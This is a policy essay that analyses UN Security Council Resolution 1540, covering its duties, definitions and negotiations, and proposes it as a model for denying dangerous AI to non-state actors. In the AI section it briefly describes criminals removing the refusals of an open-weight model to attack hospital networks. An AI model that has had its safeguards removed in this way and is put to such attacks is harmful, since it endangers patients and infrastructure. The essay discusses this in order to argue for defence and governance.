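# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 as a model for keeping dangerous AI from non-state actors

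## The 2004 resolution and the question it raises for AI

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, legally obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned, which includes companies and smugglers as well as terrorist groups. All fifteen members of the Council voted for the text, including the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), any one of which could have vetoed it. Those five agreed despite being rivals, which makes the resolution a natural precedent for keeping dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) from terrorists and criminals.

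### The gap before 2004

Before 2004, three treaties contained most of the law on these weapons: the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Their drafters mainly wanted to stop weapons spreading from one state to another, as Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The chemical convention is a partial exception, because its Article VII obliges member states to pass criminal laws against individuals who acquire or use chemical weapons. The biological convention has a similar but weaker clause, and the NPT has none. Groups of exporting states also coordinated their export controls informally. These groups could revise their guidelines quickly, but they had few members.

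The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo showed what this left open. On 20 March 1995 its members punctured bags of the nerve agent sarin on trains in the Tokyo subway. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Nine months earlier the sect had sprayed sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The sect made the sarin itself. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that its engineers designed a plant to produce thousands of kilograms a year and fitted it with first-rate equipment "purchased over-the-counter". The sect used a front company to get the raw materials. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, police in Nagano prefecture traced purchases to that company within a month of the Matsumoto attack, some eight months before the Tokyo attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the one treaty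 with a detailed clause on individuals, did not enter into force until 1997.

Aum was rich for a terrorist group. One of its leaders put its worth at about $1.5 billion, and Olson estimates its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000. But when the sect tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax, nobody reported an injury. Olson suggests several possible reasons, including the wrong agents and poor handling, and notes that the sect had little success recruiting biologists.

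According to Ahlström, governments hardly discussed proliferation to private groups before the attacks of 11 September 2001, even after the Tokyo attack. The hijackers used no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but after the attacks few governments doubted that a private group might want to kill on that scale. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, counts reports that al-Qaeda was seeking such weapons among the resolution's triggers. Remarks attributed to Osama bin Laden described this effort as a "religious duty".

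Abdul Qadeer Khan, a scientist who had helped to build Pakistan's nuclear programme, went on to run his own export business. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan and his suppliers offered Iran, Libya and North Korea centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), whole plants for enriching it and even a design for a nuclear weapon. The network came to light in 2003, when the United States and its partners stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, less than three months before the Council voted.

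Khan's network was only partly private. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes it as a hybrid that drew on a state programme's technology and private firms' skills. Its customers were governments. Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of the nuclear black market, found that the buyers were also states before Khan, when the suppliers were generally private merchants. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes a "privatization of proliferation" in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers increasingly supplied states that wanted weapons.

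Aum bought for its own use, while Khan sold to states, so a law against terrorists alone would have missed Khan. This is why it matters that the resolution's definition of a non-state actor depends on whether a state has authorised the activity. As Ahlström points out, the definition applies regardless of whether the person is motivated by money or politics.

### What the Security Council did about it

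The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* addressed both problems by imposing duties on states. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states, so the rules applied at once to governments that had never joined the treaties. Every state must refuse support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire or traffic in such weapons, secure the related materials on its territory, and control their export. A committee of Council members, known as the 1540 Committee, monitors what states do and helps those that ask. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

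Resolution 1540 obliges each state to police its own territory with its own laws, customs officers and courts. It creates no international force to board ships or raid laboratories, and the Stimson Center notes that it requires no sanctions against a state that falls short. Early drafts called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments if necessary, but Datan records that the negotiators removed the word. Boarding ships falls under the Proliferation Security Initiative, a separate, voluntary arrangement that the United States launched in 2003. Each of the resolution's three binding duties covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, though Khan's part in its history can make it look like a purely nuclear measure. That breadth is useful for a comparison with AI, because much of what the Council wanted states to control, such as chemicals, laboratory equipment and technical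 knowledge, also has ordinary civilian uses.

### A defender that works under limits

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues the aims its developers and operators intend, and those aims are decent. Developers cannot yet be sure that a very capable system is aligned, so they also limit what it can do, for example by withholding an ability or requiring a person's approval before it acts. Some aligned systems may be safe only because of these limits, and would become dangerous to the people they serve if the limits were removed.

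*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a concrete case. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. It shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could strengthen their systems. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive queries about cybersecurity and biology.

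Suppose a water company's security staff depend on Claude Fable 5. The block that stops a criminal from asking how to break into a pumping station's controls may also stop the staff from asking how a criminal would do it. The staff and their model together are a *restricted defender*, meaning an aligned AI system and its operators who must protect people while safety limits reduce the system's capabilities or narrow its permitted actions.

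The other side may have an *unrestricted system*, an AI system that someone willing to attack runs without such limits. The easiest way to get one is to start from an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers set by its training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy, run and alter the model. MacCarthy and Schonander, drawing on a US government report of July 2024, note that users can do this without the developer's knowledge or control, so the original safeguards are hard to keep in place. For example, an extortion gang is running an unrestricted system if it downloads such a model, trains away its refusals and uses it to probe hospital networks.

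The gang is also a *small actor*, meaning a non-state actor with far fewer resources than a major state. So is a terrorist cell or one person with a grudge. Aum Shinrikyo counts as a small actor despite its fortune, but a giant technology company is a non-state actor too large to count. A *peer rival* is a state whose AI resources are comparable to those of the state that runs the defender. For a defender in the United States, the obvious example is China.

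How much a defender's limits weaken it depends greatly on the opponent. Against a gang with an altered public model, a defender may have better models, more computing power and more skilled staff, and can perhaps succeed despite its limits. A peer rival could match it in all of these and accept no limits. The question for AI is whether a defender that keeps its limits can still protect people from systems that have none.

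### The proposal

Resolution 1540 suggests an indirect answer, reducing the number of attackers without trying to change the defender's limits. The proposal has the following steps.

1. Major states, whatever divides them, share an interest in denying small actors dangerous AI, because a terrorist cell or criminal group that had it could strike any of them.
2. Each state therefore polices its own territory, as Resolution 1540 already requires for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
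3. A restricted defender then has to face only the few small actors who slip through.
4. Against opponents so few and so weak, the defender can do its job without giving up the limits that keep it safe.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for the first step and much of the second. It holds that all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists, and it calls on states to guard advanced AI chips and model weights as they guard the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. It warns that widely available AI with the skills of a hacker or a virologist would make it easier to cause a catastrophe. Aum's record gives this concern some support. The sect had money, buildings and willing workers, but it had little success in recruiting trained biologists. Easily available expert advice could have made up for some of the missing expertise,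 though it might not have been enough, since Olson lists other possible causes of failure.

Two details of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument need adjusting to fit the 1540 model. They credit the NPT with uniting the powers to keep fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, out of terrorists' hands. According to Ahlström, the NPT was not equipped to do this, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 partly to fill the gap, so the resolution is the closer precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues also count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors whom the great powers should keep from dangerous AI. Under the resolution, however, a pariah state is one of the governments that must police non-state actors, and rules about those actors do not forbid it to build anything for itself.

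Governments have begun work on the first step. During the Beijing summit in May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the US and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt the financial system. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that in September the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents. By November they were preparing a dialogue in Shenzhen at which they would share testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). These arrangements involve only two governments, whereas a measure like Resolution 1540 would bind every state, including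 those with no advanced AI industry whose territory a small actor might still use.

Even if the policing worked, rules modelled on Resolution 1540 would cover only non-state actors. They would not apply to a peer rival's own AI systems, including any that its armed forces or intelligence services run without limits, and the restricted defender might have to face those as well.

The other doubt is whether rivals would cooperate. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the May protocol in an interview, he also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI. He added that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead.

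## What Resolution 1540 requires of states

The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) has a preamble, twelve numbered paragraphs and a footnote with three definitions. The opening verb of a numbered paragraph generally shows whether states must comply, since "decides" introduces an obligation and "calls upon" introduces a recommendation. The binding decisions are in paragraphs 1 to 5. The drafters had grouped them there at the request of Pakistan, then an elected member, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), at which the Council voted.

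### The three main duties

Paragraph 1 concerns a government's own conduct. No state may give "any form of support" to a non-state actor that attempts to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads this as covering money, goods and technology as well as finished weapons, at every stage of acquisition. A government would break the rule if a state laboratory taught a terrorist cell to handle nerve agents or, on the plain wording, if it paid the cell's rent.

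Paragraph 2 requires each state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to do any of these things, to attempt them, or to assist or finance them. The paragraph mentions terrorist purposes "in particular", but the ban is not limited to them. Ahlström reports that the 1540 Committee cautioned states that had criminalised only terrorists' acquisition of such weapons, because the duty covers all non-state actors. The committee also found that export-control laws could not satisfy paragraph 2 by themselves. Such laws would not cover a chemist who makes sarin for use in the same town.

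Paragraph 3 deals with the goods. States must control the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", a term that takes in much ordinary industrial equipment. The paragraph lists four kinds of measure:

- (a) accounting for the items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport, so that somebody would notice if a drum of chemicals went missing;
- (b) physical protection, such as guards and locked stores;
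- (c) border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering (a broker arranges a sale between other people and may never touch the goods);
- (d) controls on export, re-export, transit through the country and trans-shipment, which means unloading goods and reloading them on the way.

Item (d) also covers finance and transport for such trade. It requires states to check who will finally receive the goods (end-user controls) and to set criminal or civil penalties for breaking the export rules.

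Paragraph 3 applies whether or not a non-state actor is involved, unlike paragraphs 1 and 2. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing for the British institute Chatham House, point out that the controls must apply whether a state, a company or a terrorist group has the items. An army depot therefore needs an inventory and guards as much as a private chemical plant does. States that own nothing dangerous have to legislate too. Some governments apparently thought otherwise, and the committee replied that the requirement was "direct and binding" on all states. It warned that without uniform controls, some countries could become "proliferation pathways".

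These paragraphs repeatedly use the words "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution gives no test for either. In practice, as Ahlström observes, each state decides for itself. The drafters intended this. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate six days before the vote, the French ambassador explained that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state free to choose its penalties, regulations and practical measures. This made the resolution easier to accept, but it also means that one state may imprison an illegal exporter for ten years while another imposes a fine, and both can report compliance.

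### The committee and the national reports

Paragraph 4 set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, for a period of no more than two years. It also called on every state to send the committee a first report within six months, describing the steps it had taken or intended to take. This request is worded more softly than the first three paragraphs, since the Council "decides" to create the committee but "calls upon" states to report to it. The American ambassador told the open debate that his government did not expect every state to have fully carried out the resolution by the time it reported.

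Council members disagreed about what the committee would do with the reports. Pakistan understood that it would "merely collate and submit" them. Russia expected it to analyse them as well, and Britain wanted it to help countries compare experience and identify where they needed technical assistance. The committee's practice has been closer to the British and Russian views. A Group of Experts with up to nine members assists it. The committee keeps a matrix for each state, a table that lists, for each obligation in the resolution, the measures the state has taken or plans to take.

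The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that an "X" in a matrix box means the committee considers that the state has taken steps or has cited a relevant law, not necessarily that it has fully met the obligation. A question mark means that the cited measures may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means only that neither the state nor the committee has supplied any information. The matrix therefore records laws and measures much better than their enforcement.

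The 1540 Committee relies mainly on dialogue and assistance. Under paragraph 7, states that lack laws, experience or money can ask for help, and the committee passes their requests to governments and organisations that have offered it. The committee does not investigate or prosecute violations, and it is not a sanctions committee. It works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. The Council renewed the committee's mandate in 2022 and ordered periodic reviews of how far states have carried out the resolution, the first before December 2027, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022).

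Most of the remaining paragraphs are recommendations. The Council encourages states to draw up national control lists, to tell industry what the law requires of it, and to cooperate against trafficking.

### What the definitions cover

Under the UN Security Council's definition, a person or firm is a non-state actor only when no state has lawfully authorised the activity. A defence contractor that moves chemical weapons to a destruction plant under a government permit is acting under lawful authority, but the same contractor would be a non-state actor if it moved them without the permit, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst confirm.

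The definition is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a state gave its authority. Datan finds it unclear whether it would have caught A. Q. Khan's network, in which deliberately blurred lines of state authority let Pakistan plausibly deny involvement. Any state's authority counts, not only that of the seller's country, so a front company that buys equipment for a foreign government with that government's lawful approval is arguably not a non-state actor. In that case, the seller's country would have to rely on its controls under paragraph 3.

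The resolution defines "means of delivery" much more narrowly, as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver one of the three kinds of weapon and are "specially designed for such use". This excludes a piloted crop-duster, and also a hobby drone, at least until somebody modifies it to spray a toxin. Earlier drafts covered systems merely intended for such use. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst explain that the final wording protects legitimate trade in missiles and drones. Pakistan's ambassador asked who would judge what a system was designed for, and the resolution does not name anyone. Excluding the crop-duster matters less because the toxin in its tank is itself a biological weapon, to which paragraphs 1 and 2 apply.

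The term "related materials" causes the most trouble in practice. It covers materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, make or use the weapons and that either fall under "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or appear on "national control lists". Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. For example, a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel can be used to make many industrial chemicals as well as nerve agents.

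But the resolution does not specify which treaties and arrangements are relevant, or whose national list counts. The reactor vessel is on the list of the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods. The group had just over thirty members in 2004. Pakistan objected in the open debate that the lists of such "closed regimes" could not automatically apply to states outside them. Peru complained that the draft had no list, which could lead to conflicting interpretations. The final text has none either, and the 1540 Committee does not require states to adopt any particular list. A country that belongs to no such group and has no national list can therefore argue that the vessel is not a related material on its territory.

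The three definitions apply "for the purpose of this resolution only", but the Council later reused one of them. Resolution 1887 (2009), reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), refers to non-state actors "as defined in" Resolution 1540.

### What Chapter VII adds

A treaty normally binds a state only after the state agrees to it, usually by ratification. Resolution 1540 needed no ratification because every UN member had already promised, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. It took effect for all 191 members on the day of the vote, including those that had objected to fifteen governments making general law for everyone else.

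Brazil and Algeria argued that Article 25 was sufficient and that the Council did not need to invoke Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to peace. If the sponsors insisted, both countries wanted Chapter VII to cover only the first three paragraphs. The sponsors applied it to the whole resolution. Spain's ambassador said that this left no doubt that the resolution was binding and sent a strong political message. The British ambassador said that it would also strengthen governments' position when they introduced tough controls at home.

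Other governments worried that Chapter VII also allows the Council to order economic sanctions, under Article 41, and to use armed force, under Article 42. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, noticed that the draft also included the need "to combat by all means" the threat from terrorism. He said this wording, together with the reference to Chapter VII, raised a "legitimate fear" that the sponsors wanted an authorisation that could justify coercion, including force. He was also uneasy about a paragraph in which the Council reserved the right to take further decisions.

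Britain replied that "any enforcement action would require a new Council decision". The American ambassador said the draft was "not about enforcement". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst reach the same conclusion on legal grounds. The Council has to authorise force explicitly, often by permitting "all necessary means", and Resolution 1540 contains no such language, so its citation of Chapter VII does not entitle any state to attack another.

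Chile had asked the sponsors to write the assurance into the resolution, but they did not. The phrase that troubled Akram is still in the preamble, qualified by the words "in accordance with the Charter". The Philippines, which co-sponsored the final text, said it accepted the sponsors' promises as "articles of faith". There was some reason for caution because, as Datan recalls, the United States and Britain had relied on an earlier resolution to justify invading Iraq, although other Council members and many lawyers denied that it authorised the war. Datan considers a similar claim based on Resolution 1540 politically infeasible but possible in theory.

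The more likely problem is that a state ignores the resolution and faces no penalty. The committee can report this to the Council and publicize it, but the Council would have to vote again to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members could veto them.

### A shipment from seller to terrorist

Suppose a trading company sells a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel to a firm that claims to make paint but is a front for a terrorist cell that wants to produce sarin. The reactor vessel leaves the seller's country by sea, changes ships at a port in a second country and goes on to the buyer in a third.

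The seller's country has the most to do. Paragraphs 3(a) and (b) require it to make sure that whoever holds the vessel keeps track of it and guards it. Paragraph 3(d) requires it to have an export-control law, which would typically require the company to apply for a licence. Officials should then check the buyer, and they can refuse the licence if they find that the paint maker has no factory and no customers. If the company ships the vessel anyway, it is acting without state authority and the country must be able to punish it.

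The export law matters because paragraph 2 covers weapons but does not mention related materials, such as a reactor vessel. Under paragraph 2, the seller of a vessel could be prosecuted only for assisting someone else's attempt to make a weapon, and a prosecutor would ordinarily have to prove that the seller knew what the buyer was planning. Under an export law, proving that the seller had no licence may be enough to convict. If an official approves the sale knowing the buyer's purpose, the country itself has broken paragraph 1.

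A bank may finance the sale, and a shipping line will carry the vessel. Paragraph 3(d) requires the countries where those businesses operate to control these services too.

Paragraphs 3(c) and (d) require the second country to have border controls at the port and a law on transit and trans-shipment. If the country has no such law, perhaps because it has no chemical industry and never saw the need, its customs officers might open the crate, recognise the vessel and have no legal ground for keeping it. A careful smuggler could make better use of the gap by having the trading company name a dealer at the port as the final customer. Officials in the seller's country would investigate the dealer, find a genuine business and grant the licence. The dealer would then send the vessel on with new papers, and no law at the port would prevent this. Ahlström reports that in 2006 the 1540 Committee found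 that only a limited number of states controlled the trans-shipment or re-export of dual-use goods, and warned that smugglers could exploit this as free-trade zones spread.

Once the second ship is on the high seas, other countries' navies cannot simply stop it. Paragraph 10 asks states to cooperate against trafficking, but Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that it gives no legal basis for boarding a ship without the consent of the country whose flag it flies.

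The buyer's country is the last that can intervene. Paragraph 3(c) requires it to have border controls, and paragraph 2 requires a law that makes it a crime for the cell to attempt to produce sarin or for others to help or fund the attempt. Without such a law, police who find the vessel and the recipe may still have to look for some other offence to charge, and the cell could order another vessel if it lost this one.

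Any one of the three countries could stop the shipment if it had the right law and someone checked the crate. But the smuggler chooses the route and can avoid a strict port by using another, which wastes the work of the exporting country's licensing office. The Council therefore wanted every state to have these laws, including states with no weapons and little industry.

A state's own law can sometimes make up for a gap in another country's law. *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (Gibson and Shirazyan, 2012) explains that international law lets a state regulate its citizens and companies wherever they act. Switzerland can imprison a Swiss citizen or resident for up to ten years for brokering chemical weapons in another country, even if the act is legal there, as long as it violates a treaty to which Switzerland belongs. If the dealer at the port were a citizen of a country whose export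 law also applied abroad, that country could prosecute even though the port state could not. But only 51 of the 179 states whose matrices Gibson and Shirazyan examined had reported that any of their relevant laws applied abroad.

The resolution also applies differently when the buyer is a government. The centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*, for example, were bound for Libya's state programme. If the resolution had existed in 2003, its ban on supporting non-state actors would not have applied to Libya's purchase for itself. The export and transit controls in paragraph 3 would still have applied to the countries along the route, because those duties do not depend on who the buyer is.

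### What the resolution leaves alone

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter override its obligations under other treaties. The resolution could therefore have overridden existing agreements on these weapons. Paragraph 5 prevents this by providing that nothing in the resolution alters the rights and duties of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, or the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must still give up chemical weapons and accept inspections.

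The resolution does not require countries outside the treaties to join them. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, secured changes to the wording to ensure this. After voting in favour, Akram said Pakistan would go on developing its nuclear and missile forces and would not accept "any demand for access, much less inspections", though the resolution gave nobody the power to make such a demand.

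Resolution 1540 did not change the terms on which the Security Council's five permanent members hold nuclear weapons. It requires them to guard their stockpiles, control their exporters and prosecute their own traffickers, and the British ambassador stressed after the vote that its duties applied to permanent members as much as to anyone else. But its references to disarmament are in the preamble, which creates no obligations, and Spain's ambassador acknowledged that the resolution would not make states with such weapons disarm any faster. Any disarmament obligations the five have come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article VI commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

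## How rival powers agreed on the resolution, and what rivalry later did to it

The five permanent members wrote most of Resolution 1540 among themselves, and they left their own nuclear arsenals out of it. That helps explain how they could agree in April 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq had split them. China, France and Russia had opposed the war, which the United States and Britain started without the Council's explicit approval.

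### From Bush's speech to a joint draft

On 23 September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a new "anti-proliferation" resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly. As Ahlström reports, Bush wanted it to call on every member state to make proliferation a crime, "enact strict export controls consistent with international standards" and secure sensitive materials within its borders. The negotiators included all three requests in paragraphs 2 and 3 of the final text, but made them obligations instead of calls to act.

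According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, American and British officials discussed early versions of the resolution with each other, then brought in China, France and Russia. Russia had its own informal draft. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says an American draft began circulating among the five permanent members in December 2003. They debated it for months before the Council's ten elected members could join in.

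The Khan affair broke during the negotiations, and Khan's confession in February 2004 gave the negotiators a real example of a private supplier of nuclear equipment. The affair also put Pakistan in an awkward position, because it became one of the draft's sharpest critics but could hardly oppose the aim. Akram (2004) said in *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, his explanation of Pakistan's vote, that his government had supported the non-proliferation goals Bush set out in a speech that February.

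### What the five wanted and what they gave up

The five permanent members negotiated in private and published no minutes, so the evidence for what each wanted comes from public speeches and changes to the draft resolution.

The United States wanted binding rules quickly. According to *U.S. Urges Adoption of Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), Ambassador James Cunningham told the open debate on 22 April that the resolution was the quickest way to stem the threat of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. He also spoke of "outlaw regimes" that might possess them. The final text dealt much less with regimes than with private groups, since its first two paragraphs concern only non-state actors. That probably made it easier to accept for governments that feared being called outlaws or that traded with countries Washington described that way.

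Russia had its own reasons to fear terrorism. In October 2002, Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russia joined France, Britain and the United States in sponsoring the final draft. China voted for it but did not sponsor it.

The clearest change during the talks was the removal of the call to interdict suspicious shipments. Accounts of the negotiation usually credit China with this, which is plausible because China had stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative, the American-led arrangement for stopping such shipments, and doubted that it was lawful. The deletion certainly suited China, but other governments had similar doubts about boarding ships on the high seas, so it is harder to show that China alone secured it.

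None of the five permanent members had to give up anything it valued. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognised all five as nuclear-weapon states, and the resolution did not change that. They also had most of the export controls and criminal laws that the resolution demanded, so other governments would have to pass most of the new legislation. The committee could not inspect their depots, and each of them could veto any sanctions against itself.

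The permanent members did take on some real duties. Russia now had a legal obligation to guard and account for the contents of its nuclear stores, which had worried Western governments since the collapse of the Soviet Union. But it was already doing some of this work with American money, and it had its own reasons to prevent theft. Terrorists and illegal dealers stood to lose most, and no permanent member was willing to defend their interests.

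A demand for disarmament would have required the five permanent members to give up much more. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that even the preamble's one explicit mention of disarmament was added only after consultations on an earlier draft.

### The objections of the states left out

The closed drafting caused what Ahlström calls "some consternation" among other UN members. Several of them asked for a public debate, and the Council held one on 22 April, although its members normally discuss drafts in private. More than thirty states from outside the Council spoke. Ireland spoke for the European Union and Malaysia for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries.

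Ahlström finds that a majority of delegations agreed on the importance of the draft's substance, but that a majority also had reservations about the Council legislating for all other states. The United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004), a press release issued on the day of the debate, reports the same mix of support and reservations.

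India accepted that the matter was urgent, but it was troubled that the Council had begun to assume "new and wider powers of legislation on behalf of the international community". Under the draft, the same fifteen governments would both write the rules and check whether other states followed them, and India's representative asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" India also feared that the Council was upsetting its balance of power with the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. It had a particular reason for unease because it had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers, whose terms on nuclear weapons India had refused for decades, were now writing rules for it on the same subject.

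Pakistan was in the same position, and Akram made a related argument in the UN Security Council debate. He said that a body of fifteen states was not representative and could not enforce the obligations of the five members that kept nuclear weapons, because those members also held the veto. His point about the veto is hard to answer, because the resolution legally binds the permanent members as much as it binds Peru, but only Peru could face sanctions for ignoring it.

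Norway objected to the substance of the draft. Its representative called non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin" and said that irreversibly destroying stockpiles was the best guarantee that they would not fall into the wrong hands. On this view, guarding a stockpile of nerve agent is second best to destroying it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say that Norway spoke for many. Other delegations worried that the Council would undermine the open forums in which all states negotiate disarmament, or that tighter controls would keep poorer countries from using nuclear, chemical and biological technology for peaceful purposes.

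Several speakers said states should negotiate a treaty instead. The supporters' best reply was that a treaty would take too long, and some critics conceded this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, took four years to come into force after negotiations ended. Ahlström adds that reopening the existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons would have risked long and politically complicated talks. Smugglers could also have used any country that stayed out of a new treaty.

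Germany joined Britain and the United States in assuring the critics that the draft authorised no enforcement, and said explicitly that no state could act alone against another that failed to comply. Spain cited Resolution 1373 as a precedent and saw the new resolution as a continuation of it. The Council had adopted Resolution 1373 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, imposing general counter-terrorism duties on every state under Chapter VII.

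Nobody gave India a satisfactory answer. The 1540 Committee consists of the members of the Security Council, so they would be monitoring themselves. Lawyers dispute whether any court can provide an outside check by reviewing the Council's decisions. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states would have to treat whatever the Council adopted as valid unless the International Court of Justice took up such a case.

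On 28 April all fifteen members voted in favour, including Pakistan and the other elected members that had criticised the draft. All but Angola and Benin then spoke to explain their positions (United Nations, 2004).

### Did the Council have the power?

Ahlström's legal analysis addresses the charge that the Council exceeded its authority. Article 39 of the Charter lets the Council choose measures under Article 41 or 42 once it has determined that there is a threat to the peace. A critic could therefore argue either that no such threat existed or that general legislation is not one of the measures the Council may take.

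The Council has wide discretion on the first point. It had indicated at least three times before 2004 that the spread of these weapons threatened peace: in a statement by heads of state and government in 1992, in a resolution on North Korea in 1993, and in one on the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests in 1998. But in 2004 it declared a general threat, not tied to any country or event. Some international lawyers argue that Chapter VII allows the Council to respond only to specific situations. Ahlström replies that the Council had usually acted that way, but that the wording of Article 39 does not require it.

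The second point concerns Article 41, which lists measures such as interrupting economic relations. Ahlström notes that these are only examples. The Council had already used Chapter VII to impose general obligations in other fields, and he cites a ruling of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia to support the Council's power to do so. He concludes that nothing in the Charter makes the resolution "manifestly ultra vires", or clearly beyond the Council's powers.

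He also records a more awkward argument, that the Charter lets the Council and the General Assembly only make recommendations on the size and make-up of national armaments. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state is bound only by limits on its armaments that it has accepted. A Council order that every country cut its missile force would face this objection. Resolution 1540 mostly avoids it because it sets no ceiling on any government's weapons. By protecting their own arsenals, the permanent members also made the resolution easier to defend in law.

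Ahlström separates the question of whether legislation by the Council is legal from whether it is legitimate and effective, and he takes states' behaviour as the main evidence of whether they accept it. Some legal writers go further and argue that even a resolution that exceeds the Council's powers can become accepted if states act on it.

The objections continued after the vote. Reaching Critical Will reports that at another open debate in February 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy that the Council had acted as a legislature. Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might permit actions contrary to the Charter. South Africa said that the world would face the threat of nuclear catastrophe as long as nuclear weapons existed.

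### The renewal of 2022

In 2004 the permanent members were rivals but cooperated on many issues. By late 2022 Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the United States, Britain and France, which had sponsored Resolution 1540 with Russia, were arming the Ukrainians. The Council still voted unanimously on 30 November 2022, nine months into the war, for Resolution 2663, which extended the 1540 Committee's mandate by ten years.

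The renewal is good evidence that a shared interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists can survive a severe conflict. But each of the five permanent members gave up little by allowing it. A government that vetoed it would have had to explain why it was shutting down the Council's main body for this purpose, and would have gained almost nothing, because it could already obstruct the committee from inside.

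The vote also concerned only the committee. The duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 have no expiry date, so a state would still have to ban private sarin production if the committee ceased to exist. To repeal those duties, the Council would have to adopt another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

The committee has no such protection, because it needs its members' agreement repeatedly. Each year it must adopt a programme of work and get a chair. It also has to fill vacancies among its experts and approve their trips. Rivalry has done its damage at these steps, because the consensus rule lets one government hold up any of them without voting against the resolution itself.

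### Programmes, experts and travel

By August 2025 the committee had not adopted a programme of work for 2025. It had held only two official meetings so far that year, compared with seven in 2024. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, a summary of that month's Council debate, reports that the American delegate blamed "persistent obstructionism" and named two countries as responsible.

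The American delegate accused Russia of keeping the Group of Experts away from training courses and conferences, particularly those that Western countries had paid for, and also those on sensitive subjects such as making synthetic pathogens or investigating chemical attacks. Russia had recently objected to an expert attending a forum on how countries carry out the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, a subject very close to the committee's work. Britain also complained that "unwarranted objections" had kept experts from outreach events, though the summary does not record it naming anyone.

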